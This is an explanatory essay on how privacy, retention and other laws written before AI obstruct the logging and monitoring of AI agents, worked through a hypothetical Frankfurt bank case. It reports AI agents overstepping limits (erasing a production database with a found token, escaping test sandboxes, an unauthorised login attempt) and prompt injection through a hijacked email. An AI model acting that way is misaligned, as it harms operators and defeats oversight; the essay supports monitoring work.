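# How laws written before AI can obstruct the safety monitoring of AI systems

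## What an agent log contains and how an older law can obstruct it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent opens files, runs programs and sends messages on somebody's behalf, often with nobody watching. Its overseers learn what it did mainly from the agent log, the record of a run from the first instruction to the last action. Monitoring an agent means collecting, keeping and examining these logs, by machine or by people, to find misuse or misbehaviour.

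Laws on privacy, data retention, wiretapping, employment and access to computers can make an agent log unlawful to collect, force its early deletion or make it expensive to keep. Legislators wrote these laws largely to protect people from surveillance and intrusion, and an agent log contains information about many people: the person who started the agent, anyone who appears in the files it opened, and anyone who sent it a message or received one from it. The burden falls on developers, the companies that train the models and usually run them for others, and on deployers, the organisations that use agents and are often the developers' business customers.

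### A coding agent at a Frankfurt bank

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a bank in Frankfurt starts a coding agent on her company laptop, under her own account. A US developer sells the agent and runs the model behind it. The engineer asks the agent to find out why a nightly payment import keeps failing. The agent opens the records of several hundred customers to find the ones that break the import. It emails a supplier in California, whose software produces the payment files, to ask about a format change, and the supplier replies. The agent then tries and fails to log in to another of the bank's systems, which nobody had given it access to.

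*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem. It searched files unrelated to its task, found a token that gave access to the company's cloud account, and used it to erase the volume that stored the production database.

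### What the log holds

A model by itself only produces text. The program that turns it into an agent is called the harness. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, said in a comment to the US government that the harness manages prompts, formats tool calls, carries context from one turn to the next and runs the loop that keeps the model working until the task is done. Because every action passes through the harness, Anthropic calls it the natural place for logging.

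In Frankfurt, the loop would run roughly like this. The harness on the laptop sends the engineer's request to the developer's server. The model returns some reasoning and a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the earlier text, and sends all of it to the model. This may repeat hundreds of times. A customer record that the agent opens on the laptop therefore reaches the developer in the next prompt, and both the bank and the developer can end up with a nearly complete log.

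The log begins with the engineer's request and any standing instructions from the developer and the bank. Overseers need these to judge whether the agent went beyond its task. In October 2026 the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so overseers cannot apply the definition without seeing the instructions.

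The next part of the log is the visible reasoning, the text that the model writes before each step. Before the failed login, the model might have written that the other system probably holds a backup of the payment data. Or it might have written that the bank's access rules are in the way and that an old password could get around them. The list of actions would be the same in both cases, but the bank would want to respond very differently.

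The tool calls record what the agent asked its tools to do: the commands, the file names, and the address and wording of the email. They also record its failed attempts. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in its comment on *security considerations for artificial intelligence agents* that limits on an agent's access always leave some risk, which overseers can only deal with while the agent is running. It proposes a standard format for reporting near-misses, including blocked attempts. The Frankfurt login was blocked and did no damage, so without a record of it the bank would have no reason to investigate.

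Tool outputs usually take up the most room in the log and contain most of its information about outsiders. Here they include the customer records, the supplier's reply and the error message from the login. Monitors need these outputs because they can reveal prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. According to Anthropic, an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it. Suppose a hacker had taken over the supplier's email account, and the reply contained a line telling the agent to open the other system. The bank would then be dealing with an attack from outside, and the three agencies would not treat the agent's conduct as the primary cause of a control incident. The bank could tell whether this had happened only from the text of the email.

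Last, the log shows which account and permissions the agent used. The Frankfurt agent used the engineer's, so the bank's other systems record its actions as hers. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) describes a large group of companies that want agents to have their own verifiable identities. When an agent doesn't have one, its log is also a record of what a named employee appears to have done.

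Conventional security records leave most of this out. They are good at showing what a system is allowed to do, but Goli (2026) argues in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that security teams also need evidence to reconstruct what an agent actually did. Darinor's practitioner's guide, *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), says that ordinary logging leaves reviewers unable to tell what input the model received, why it picked a particular tool and whose authority it acted under. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with no access to the personnel system that works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it had permission to read. A monitor that looks for stolen passwords or odd network traffic would find nothing wrong, so overseers want the content of the run as well as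 its outline. Much of the conflict with older laws arises because privacy and wiretap laws tend to protect content most closely.

A complete log does not guarantee good oversight. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) describes the relation between user and agent as what economists call information asymmetry, where one side has information the other lacks. A log narrows that gap. But Kolt doubts that monitoring will work as well on AI agents as on human ones, because AI agents act at great speed and scale, and their decisions can be hard to interpret. So the value of a log that a law prevents is uncertain, and probably varies a good deal between uses.

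### Whose interests the log touches

Five parties have a stake in the Frankfurt log, but only the engineer chose to start the agent. The customers and the supplier may not know the agent exists.

| Party | What the log holds about it | What it has at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Her instructions, her hours and pace of work, every action under her account | Freedom from having her employer judge her by the log; proof that the agent, and not she, tried the login |
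| The bank's customers | Names, account details, payments | Confidentiality; a bank that notices when an agent misuses their records |
| The supplier | Its emails and the names of its staff | Control over who reads its correspondence |
| The bank | Its code, its customers' data, the layout and weak points of its systems | Secrecy towards outsiders; evidence if something goes wrong |
| The developer | The behaviour of its model, its own standing instructions | Early warning of faults that could recur at other customers; its trade secrets; its liability for holding other people's data |

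Several of these parties both want and fear the log. The engineer is the clearest example, because the log would expose her working day to her manager but also clear her of responsibility for the login.

### Collecting, keeping, reading and passing on

Monitoring involves four operations, and a law may allow one while restricting another. Collecting means making the record, on the laptop or on the developer's server. Keeping, or retention, means storing the record for some length of time before somebody deletes it. Reading includes both an automated scan of every run and an employee opening a single log, and people may mind the employee more. Passing on means giving the log to someone outside the organisation that holds it, as when the bank sends it to the developer, or the developer sends it to an outside evaluator or a government. The US agencies ask for all four in their October guidance.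 One of its ten practices is to "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", and others include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

The value of keeping logs is easy to underrate because a log may look useless until months later. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had autonomously broken into outside systems. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that two days later Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It found that Claude models had left what should have been isolated test environments and reached the real systems of three organisations. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity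 Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth case in September.

Anthropic could do this because it still had the transcripts and was free to read them. They came from its own tests, so no customer could restrict access to them. Much less may remain from a customer's run. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps data from its programming interface for 30 days by default, but if a customer has a zero data retention arrangement, it does not store prompts and answers after processing them.

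There is also a technical reason to keep logs for a long time. Many agents save notes for later runs, and Anthropic warns that a false or malicious note can shape an agent's actions long after the note's source is gone. An investigator who has only the log of the harmful run would see an agent reasoning normally from a premise it already trusted. To find out where that premise came from, the investigator would need a log from an earlier run, which may not have been kept.

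### Five forms of unintentional obstruction

A law obstructs monitoring unintentionally when legislators made it for another purpose, before such agents existed, and it impedes monitoring as a side effect. This definition excludes a company that deletes its logs to save on storage, and a new statute that deliberately restricts the monitoring of agents. It does not imply that the older law is flawed. A rule that stops employers from reading their employees' messages still works as legislators intended, even when an agent typed some of the messages.

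The obstruction can take five forms:

- A ban makes an operation unlawful. A wiretap law may forbid anyone to acquire the content of a message in transit, and a monitor that scans the agent's email to California might do exactly that.
- A duty to delete lets the developer or the bank collect the log and then limits how long they may hold it.
- A precondition permits monitoring once something else has happened. The engineer may have to consent, or the bank may have to consult its works council, a body that employees elect and that must have a say before the employer takes certain measures.
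- A risk of being sued can stop monitoring that is in fact lawful. If the statute is unclear and the damages are high, a cautious company may give up the log without waiting for a court to rule.
- A customer's own duty of secrecy reaches the developer indirectly. The law binds the bank, which then insists by contract that the developer keep no log.

These obstacles call for different remedies. Only a legislature can lift a ban, while a precondition may take only a few months of negotiation to meet. A clear ruling or official guidance might ease the fear of lawsuits. That fear is also the hardest obstacle to document, since a company that quietly decides against a monitoring tool leaves little trace of its reasons. When a customer has a duty of secrecy, a developer that stores nothing is honouring a contract, so an observer could easily mistake the effect of a law for a commercial preference.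 A single statute can also obstruct monitoring in several of these ways, for instance by requiring consent and letting people sue when it is missing.

### NIST's question

On 8 January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government standards institute behind the October guidance, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST asked whether there are "legal and/or privacy challenges to monitoring deployment environments" for security threats. A deployment environment is any place where an agent's actions occur. NIST included the questions on monitoring, including this one, among those that respondents with little time should answer first.

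Wallsten and Lam, who reviewed the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, counted over 80 substantive comments by the 9 March deadline. The request covered topics from security threats to research priorities, so this total does not show how many respondents addressed the law. According to Wallsten and Lam's index, OpenAI addressed the questions on monitoring and Anthropic did not. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, answered the legal question.

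Wallsten and Lam sum up the filings as treating continuous monitoring as essential but immature, and they name three organisations that called logging standards underdeveloped. Privacy statutes did not cause this more basic problem. In May, NIST published its own digest of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract lists implementation guidance, information-sharing and the promotion of standards among the things respondents wanted from government, but does not mention legal obstacles to monitoring.

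## Personal data: when privacy law covers a record of what a machine did

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data across the European Union since May 2018. It covers all four operations of monitoring (collecting, keeping, reading and passing on data) because each counts as "processing" under the law. For serious breaches, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Frankfurt bank must comply with the GDPR and must have a contract requiring its US developer to handle the data accordingly. These rules apply to an agent log only if it contains personal data, and some people in the industry think it does not.

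### The argument that an agent has no privacy

CPO Magazine's *Do AI Agents Have Rights?*, an opinion piece, begins with an overheard remark. Somebody was explaining that their company could not monitor what its own developers did in their coding consoles, because of the GDPR. The article replies that agents are not "data subjects", the GDPR's term for the people whom data is about. Step by step, the argument runs:

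1. The GDPR protects data subjects, who are living people.
2. An agent is software, so it is not a data subject.
3. An agent log records what the agent did: its prompts, tool calls, outputs and requests to other systems.
4. The log is therefore "operational telemetry, not personal data deserving protection".
5. The GDPR therefore does not stand in the way of monitoring agents.

A record of what an AI agent did can be personal data if it is also information about a person. The GDPR protects only living people, and an agent is not one, but the people its records describe are still protected. For example, an electronic door lock's log shows which employee entered the building and when, so it is personal data about the employee even though a machine produced it.

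CPO Magazine mentions that an agent may use a person's credentials and retrieve sensitive data, which are two of the main ways personal data gets into the log. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) points out that deployers and regulators need to see which agent acted and on whose behalf. That will often mean recording a person's name, so a log that is useful for oversight will usually contain personal data.

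The company in the anecdote was also wrong to conclude that it had to stop monitoring because developers have privacy rights at work. The GDPR contains no such rule and permits a great deal of processing, subject to conditions. Monitoring can even help a company comply with the GDPR, as the article argues. The bank, for example, would need a log to discover that its agent had opened the records of customers unrelated to the failed import.

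### Which parts of the log are personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person is identifiable even if the identification is indirect, such as through an account number that somebody could look up. The test covers every means of identification that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

In the Frankfurt log, the customer records and the names and remarks of the supplier's staff are personal data. The engineer's account appears beside every action, so nearly every line reveals something about her working day. The model's reasoning can also be personal data. A comment that the user does not seem to know the bank's access rules is information about the engineer, even if it is wrong. The map of the bank's network and the supplier's company name are not personal data, although both may be confidential for other reasons.

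A system may also process personal data in its intermediate steps even if neither the first input nor the final output contains any, according to draft guidelines described in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026). For example, the Frankfurt engineer asked about a failing import and might get back a one-line fix, but the steps in between would contain data about several hundred customers.

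Some agent logs contain only technical data. For example, an agent that runs every night under a technical account, on invented test data, may produce a log with no personal data. But its operator cannot always be sure of this beforehand. When a Claude model left a test environment that was meant to be isolated and got into a real production database, the transcript could have included real people's data.

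The usual method of trying to take people out of a log like the bank's is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifying details with codes and keeps the key somewhere else. The leading ruling on what this achieves is the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), better known as EDPS v SRB, from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive comments.

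The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking. It also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. A comment might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote it. The SRB still had a duty to inform the commenters, because the Court judged that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, and the SRB knew who they were then. The ruling interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes as very closely modelled on the GDPR.

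This is of limited use to the bank. If it strips a log of identifying details and sends it to the developer for a study of failed logins, the GDPR might not apply to the developer's copy, provided the developer cannot trace anyone from it. The bank would still hold personal data, and would still have to tell its customers who receives it. But the developer normally gets the log while running the model, with the customer records in full, and taking names out of a later copy does not change that. Free text is also hard to strip, because a supplier's email can identify its author through details that no filter would recognise as a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has put draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) out for comment, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR's definition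 of personal data.

### Legitimate interest in three steps

Anyone who processes personal data needs at least one of the GDPR's six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Consent is poorly suited to agent logs because the bank would need it from hundreds of customers who do not know the agent exists, and any of them could withdraw it. The bank's contract with its engineer does not give it a legal basis for reading a supplier's email. A statutory duty to keep logs would provide a basis, but only for the systems it covers. That leaves legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f).

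The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted in their final form on 10 November, set out three conditions, all of which a company must meet:

- **Interest.** The company, or a third party, pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time.
- **Necessity.** It could not reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less.
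- **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the company's interest, given the kind of data, the effect on them, what they could reasonably expect, and any safeguards.

The company should make this assessment and write it down before it starts. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The bank is the controller for its own agent. The developer is only a "processor" as long as it runs the model on the bank's instructions. If the developer also scans the logs to find out whether its model misbehaves, it is pursuing its own purpose, so it is probably a controller for that scan and would have to pass the test itself.

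Recital 49, an explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble, helps with the first condition because it recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The organisations it mentions include public authorities, emergency response teams, network operators and security vendors. It does not mention banks or AI developers, but it does not exclude other organisations. The EDPB's consultation draft of *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) accepts that security measures in general can in principle rely on Article 6(1)(f).

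The recital fits agents surprisingly well for a text from 2016, because it describes security as a system's ability to resist accidental events as well as unlawful or malicious actions. An agent that enters the wrong system without an attacker's involvement could count as an accidental event. But an agent that quietly does poor work, or gives a false account of what it did, may not threaten any network. To monitor for those failures, a developer would have to name another interest, such as the reliability of its product. The GDPR doesn't prevent this, but the developer could no longer rely on the recital for support.

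The Court held in its 2023 judgment on Meta that a commercial company generally cannot claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police prevent and prosecute crime. The EDPB draft distinguishes this from a company reporting a possible crime that it comes across. So a developer should not justify keeping logs mainly on the grounds that they might later help investigators.

### The test on tool-call metadata

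Suppose the Frankfurt bank keeps only an outline of each run: the time, the account, the tool, the file path, the address of any email, and whether each call succeeded. It does not keep the text of files and messages, or the model's reasoning.

The bank has a clear interest in noticing when an agent accesses something nobody told it to. Necessity is almost as easy to show, because the bank cannot detect failed logins without recording them, though it could display a code instead of the engineer's name until something triggers an alarm. The balancing test hardly involves customers unless a file name or database query contains a name or account number, and the bank can filter for those. It always involves the engineer, because the outline shows her hours and pace of work. Employment law may add requirements to protect her. The bank will probably satisfy Article 6(1)(f) if it tells her about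 the log and stops her manager from using it to assess her.

This outline would show the failed login but not whether the supplier's reply contained hidden instructions. It also would not show anything wrong in Anthropic's example of the agent that worked out salaries from documents it had permission to read.

### The test on full content

Those gaps are the bank's best argument that it needs the whole log. A less intrusive method counts against the bank only if it works just as well, and metadata alone does not. But the bank could also examine content in less intrusive ways. A program could scan every run and pass only suspicious ones to a person. The bank could store those in full and keep an outline of the rest, or mask account numbers throughout. These designs may lose evidence. If an agent saved a false note during a run that looked harmless, the log might no longer contain the note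 by the time it caused trouble. Regulators and security engineers could easily disagree about whether such a scheme is "just as effective", and the bank bears the burden of proof.

The balance is also harder to strike. The EDPB draft warns that security cannot justify excessive processing, and that large-scale inspection of the content of communications may weigh heavily in the outcome. Customers presumably expect their bank to check who opens their records, but they would be more surprised to learn that employees of a US software company could read their payments. The supplier's staff wrote to a bank and may not have known that an agent would read the reply.

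But monitoring also benefits the people in the log, and the final guidelines give that benefit more weight. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, reports that controllers may now count the positive effects of processing in the balance, along with safeguards the GDPR already requires. The bank's customers benefit because somebody notices when an agent misuses their data. Wery also considers it an open question how far a regulator may replace a controller's reasonable judgment with its own. The bank could therefore do a careful assessment, begin monitoring, and find out years later that the regulator disagrees with its assessment.

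Automated scanning of full content can probably pass the test if people open only the suspicious runs. A developer that copies every customer's full logs into a permanent store for its own research has a much weaker case. This is my reading of the test, and it would be wrong in some cases.

### Collecting less, and reusing what is there

Even with a legal basis, the bank must follow the principle of data minimisation and hold only the data it needs for its purpose. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (draft, July 2026) give examples for companies that gather training data from the internet. Such a company can define precise criteria for collection, filter out certain categories of data, and afterwards pseudonymise what it has collected or replace some of it with synthetic data.

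A scraper can choose its websites, but the bank does not know beforehand what its agent will read. Kochar and colleagues explain that this is hard to fix because it is difficult to work out which data a request in ordinary language requires, and because irrelevant information can slip into the model's working text. They add that users tend to have to choose between giving an agent too much access and being interrupted all the time, because nobody knows at the start what the task will need. Finding the fault in the payment import, for example, might take three customer records or three hundred. The most effective step may be to let the agent open only masked copies of the records, so that the log contains only masked copies too.

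The GDPR also limits how a company can use personal data for a purpose other than the one it collected the data for. The new purpose must be compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two are linked, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people, and the safeguards. If the bank collects logs for security, it can probably use them to investigate a later incident. Using them to rank engineers would be very hard to defend. Training a new model on them falls somewhere in between. The GDPR is more lenient toward scientific research with suitable safeguards.

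A developer that wanted to search European customers' old logs for model misbehaviour, much as Anthropic reviewed old transcripts in July 2026, would be much better placed if it had named that search as a purpose from the beginning, rather than relying on a vague one. Kochar and colleagues observe that companies tend to define purposes broadly, with phrases like "improving services", which weakens data minimisation. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, has warned regulators that platforms might use legitimate interest to get around the limits on purpose.

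Keeping a monitor secret is also legally risky. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a Lithuanian case in which an online service restricted users without telling them, a practice known as "shadow blocking". The court found that deliberately withholding this information went against the GDPR's principle of lawfulness. A bank that ran a hidden monitor could face a similar objection.

### Health, religion and other sensitive data

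Unless a specific exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data, including data about health, religious belief, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so a company that passes the three-step test for legitimate interest can still break the law.

The Frankfurt log could easily contain such data, since a payment to an oncology clinic or a monthly union subscription may reveal what Article 9 protects. The Court's Meta judgment makes this worse for anyone who keeps whole logs. The Court held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

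None of the exceptions fits routine monitoring well. Getting explicit consent from every customer is impractical. The exception for legal claims might cover the log of a run that ended in a dispute, but probably not a scan of every run. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, which a company cannot create.

The EDPB draft on scraping addresses the same problem, because scrapers also collect sensitive data without looking for it. According to Europrivacy, the draft leaves room for some scrapers to rely on the Court's earlier reasoning, which took account of an operator's "responsibilities, powers, and capabilities", if they take measures to keep sensitive data out. It also stresses that there is no general exemption and that each case must be assessed separately. A bank that filters its logs could try the same argument. Email filters and malware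 scanners also pick up sensitive data, and companies run them every day, so Article 9 has evidently not stopped security monitoring in practice, though it leaves the monitoring of content on weaker legal ground than the monitoring of metadata.

### Voluntary searches under the Digital Services Act

The closest official guidance on scanning other people's content comes from a different field. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms, hosting companies and other intermediaries. It does not require them to monitor everything they carry, but under Article 7 they do not lose their protection from liability just because they voluntarily search for illegal content.

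The draft *Guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2025) said that legitimate interest is the most suitable legal basis for such searches, since no law requires them. It called the interest in protecting users from illegal content clearly legitimate, especially where a platform can spread that content to the public. It also said that the searches should, as far as possible, involve no personal data.

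The Board adopted the final version, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), on 17 September. The EDPB (2026) reported on the 33 consultation responses and its changes. Respondents welcomed the position that legitimate interest "may serve" as a basis for voluntary searches. The Board added a paragraph on the legal basis and acknowledged that detecting illegal content often requires personal data. One respondent objected that applying Article 9 to sensitive data found incidentally could hinder the removal of illegal content.

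Part of this reasoning also applies to agents. Under the GDPR, a developer that scans logs without a legal duty is in the same position as a platform that voluntarily searches for illegal posts. The acknowledgement that detection often needs personal data should also help, because detecting prompt injection seems as likely to need it as detecting illegal posts.

The Board's view of the interest itself applies less well to the Frankfurt agent. It concerned illegal content and the protection of a platform's users, and emphasised public distribution. The agent wrote to only one supplier, and its failed login was not content. The bank's customers also did not choose to use the agent, whereas people who post on a platform have chosen to use it. For the login, recital 49 is the better argument. The DSA guidelines would be more relevant to a developer looking for users who make an agent produce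 illegal material.

The draft's warnings apply at least as strongly to agents. The EDPB noted that even a low error rate produces many mistakes at scale. A monitor that checked a million runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms a day. If the system then suspended accounts with no meaningful human involvement, it might breach Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The EDPB also thought that platforms would probably need to do a formal data protection impact assessment before such searches, partly because the searches involve systematic monitoring. The same criterion would seem to apply to a developer that scans every run.

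### Guidance on AI that is still unfinished

The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* in June 2026 that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, but no draft appears to have come out by early December. An EDPB legal officer listed transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability among the guidelines' topics, but did not mention agent logs. The AI Act may not fill the gap by itself. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that it does not adequately address the privacy risks of agents that move between people's personal and professional lives.

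The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, has gone further in its draft text on chatbots and agents. Rijo reports that the draft, dated 26 August 2026, interprets an existing privacy treaty, Convention 108+, and adds no new obligations. The Council's committee planned to adopt the text in November. The draft recommends that organisations document every model, tool, memory store and data flow in an agent system, limit each agent's credentials to its task, and have a person with real authority review actions that could be irreversible. The bank could use an inventory of data flows to see where personal data can enter its logs, but would still have to work out how much of a particular run it may record.

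### California and the United Kingdom

California's privacy act gives people rights over their personal information, such as having it deleted or opting out of its sale, but does not require a company to find a legal basis before collecting it. A business may refuse to delete information it reasonably needs to help ensure "security and integrity", which includes detecting security incidents and resisting malicious or illegal actions. The use must be proportionate, so a business cannot keep everything simply by calling it security. Unlike the Frankfurt bank, however, it does not have to weigh its interest against each person's before it starts logging.

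The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced "recognised legitimate interests", for which an organisation must show that its use of the data is necessary but can skip the balancing step. They include national security, emergencies, the safeguarding of vulnerable people, and the prevention and detection of crime. The Act lists network security only as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest, which still requires balancing. If the Frankfurt run had taken place in London, the bank could probably have relied on the crime provision to look for a hacker who had hijacked the agent, but it would have had more trouble using it to look for an agent that had gone wrong by itself.

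## How long logs may be kept: duties to delete and duties to preserve

Even if the Frankfurt bank has a sound legal basis for its agent logs, it may have to delete them before anyone knows whether they matter. The GDPR limits how long a company can hold personal data and lets people demand its deletion sooner. Other rules require companies to keep records. The AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs, and a court can order a company to stop deleting data.

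### Storage limitation

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as necessary for the purpose for which the company uses it. The article sets no fixed period, so the company has to choose one, justify it, and tell people what it is or how it will be decided. Regulators sometimes give a figure for one kind of record, as Italy's did for the metadata of employees' email.

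The permitted period therefore depends on the purpose. If the bank keeps logs only to notice break-ins as they happen, it may be able to defend only a few weeks. If it also wants to reconstruct incidents discovered late, it can argue for longer, preferably with evidence of how long discovery usually takes. The possibility that logs might be needed one day is not a sufficient reason, because it would justify keeping everything forever.

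The bank can keep different parts of the log for different periods. It might delete the text of files and emails after two months, keep the outline of each run for a year, and keep the record of a suspicious run until the investigation ends. It could indefinitely keep truly anonymous statistics, such as the monthly number of failed logins by agents. Replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous while the bank still has the key. The GDPR also allows longer storage for scientific research, which might help a developer that studies how its models misbehave, but routine security monitoring would be hard to describe as research.

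### The right to erasure

Article 17 lets a person demand deletion before the period ends. The grounds include that the company no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person has successfully objected to processing based on legitimate interests. The bank will probably face objections most often, since legitimate interests are its likely legal basis. If a customer objects to her payments appearing in an agent log, the bank must show that it has compelling grounds that override her interests or that it needs the data for a legal claim. It normally has a month to respond.

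The bank could probably show such grounds for the run with the failed login. It could only say of an uneventful run that nobody can yet tell which runs will matter. That is true of every log, so a regulator might not accept it.

Two of the exceptions in Article 17 are especially relevant to logs:

- **Legal duties.** The company may refuse if EU law, or the law of a member state, requires it to process the data. A duty under American law does not count.
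- **Legal claims.** The company may refuse if it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. The bank could keep the agent's email if the supplier were threatening to sue over it. A merely conceivable lawsuit would be a weak reason.

Under Article 18, people can also require a company to keep data about them that it no longer needs, if they need the data for a legal claim. If the bank accused the Frankfurt engineer of trying to break into the other system, she could use this right to make the bank keep the log that would clear her.

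Erasing one person from an agent log is also technically difficult. A customer record that the agent opened early in the run may be repeated in hundreds of later prompts, stored on both the bank's systems and the developer's. The bank would have to find and erase every copy and tell the developer to do the same. The edited log would no longer show exactly what the model had read when it made its decisions.

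### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems used for purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, and systems that form part of certain regulated products. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, track the system's performance after its release, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the "provider", the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer.

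The minimum retention period in Article 19 applies "unless provided otherwise in the applicable Union or national law", and the article mentions "Union law on the protection of personal data" in particular. This wording comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the current Act. Article 2(7) adds that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions that deal with testing for bias and with supervised test environments. If the two laws set incompatible requirements for a log, the GDPR would therefore prevail.

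The AI Act's duty to keep logs and the GDPR's duty to delete personal data should rarely conflict. The AI Act is EU law, so its six-month minimum is a legal duty of the kind that the GDPR recognises. It gives a company a legal basis for keeping the required logs for six months and grounds to refuse demands to erase them. But Article 12 requires the logging of relevant events, which need not include the full text of every document the system opened. A bank that stored its customers' complete records for six months could not claim that the Act had required it to keep all of them. The legal position is less certain when a company wants to keep a log for longer than six months because the system's purpose seems to call for it. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a comparison of the two laws for the privacy association IAPP, finds some "tension and inconsistency" between them and lists traceability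 among the subjects where they overlap.

The minimum also does not cover every log. The Frankfurt agent repairs a payment import, which is not a listed use, so the AI Act does not require the bank to keep the log, while the GDPR still limits how long the bank can keep it. If the bank used an agent to decide who gets a loan, the Act would require it to keep the logs as part of the records it already keeps under financial services law. The Act also exempts testing before release, except in real-world conditions, so the minimum does not cover a developer's laboratory experiments with an unreleased model.

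Nobody has to comply with the minimum yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The logging rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

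Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep a system's technical documentation, unlike its logs, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Someone investigating an old incident might therefore have a full description of how the system worked but no record of what it did.

### Five requests over 48 days

A hypothetical fraud shows what a retention period does to an investigation. Someone uses an AI agent under a single account and makes five requests, twelve days apart:

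- On day 0, the agent lists the suppliers of a building company.
- On day 12, it drafts an invoice in the style of one supplier.
- On day 24, it finds out who approves the building company's payments.
- On day 36, it registers a web address that differs from the supplier's by one letter.
- On day 48, it emails the person who approves payments to say that the supplier has changed banks.

An honest office worker might make any one of these requests, except perhaps the fourth. On day 48, a developer that keeps no logs sees only the email. A developer that keeps logs for 30 days sees the last three requests, going back to day 18, and one that keeps them for six months sees all five.

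The differences grow if nobody notices the fraud on the day it happens. The table shows how many of the requests an investigator could still read, counting six months as 182 days.

| Day of the investigation | Nothing kept | 30 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 60 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

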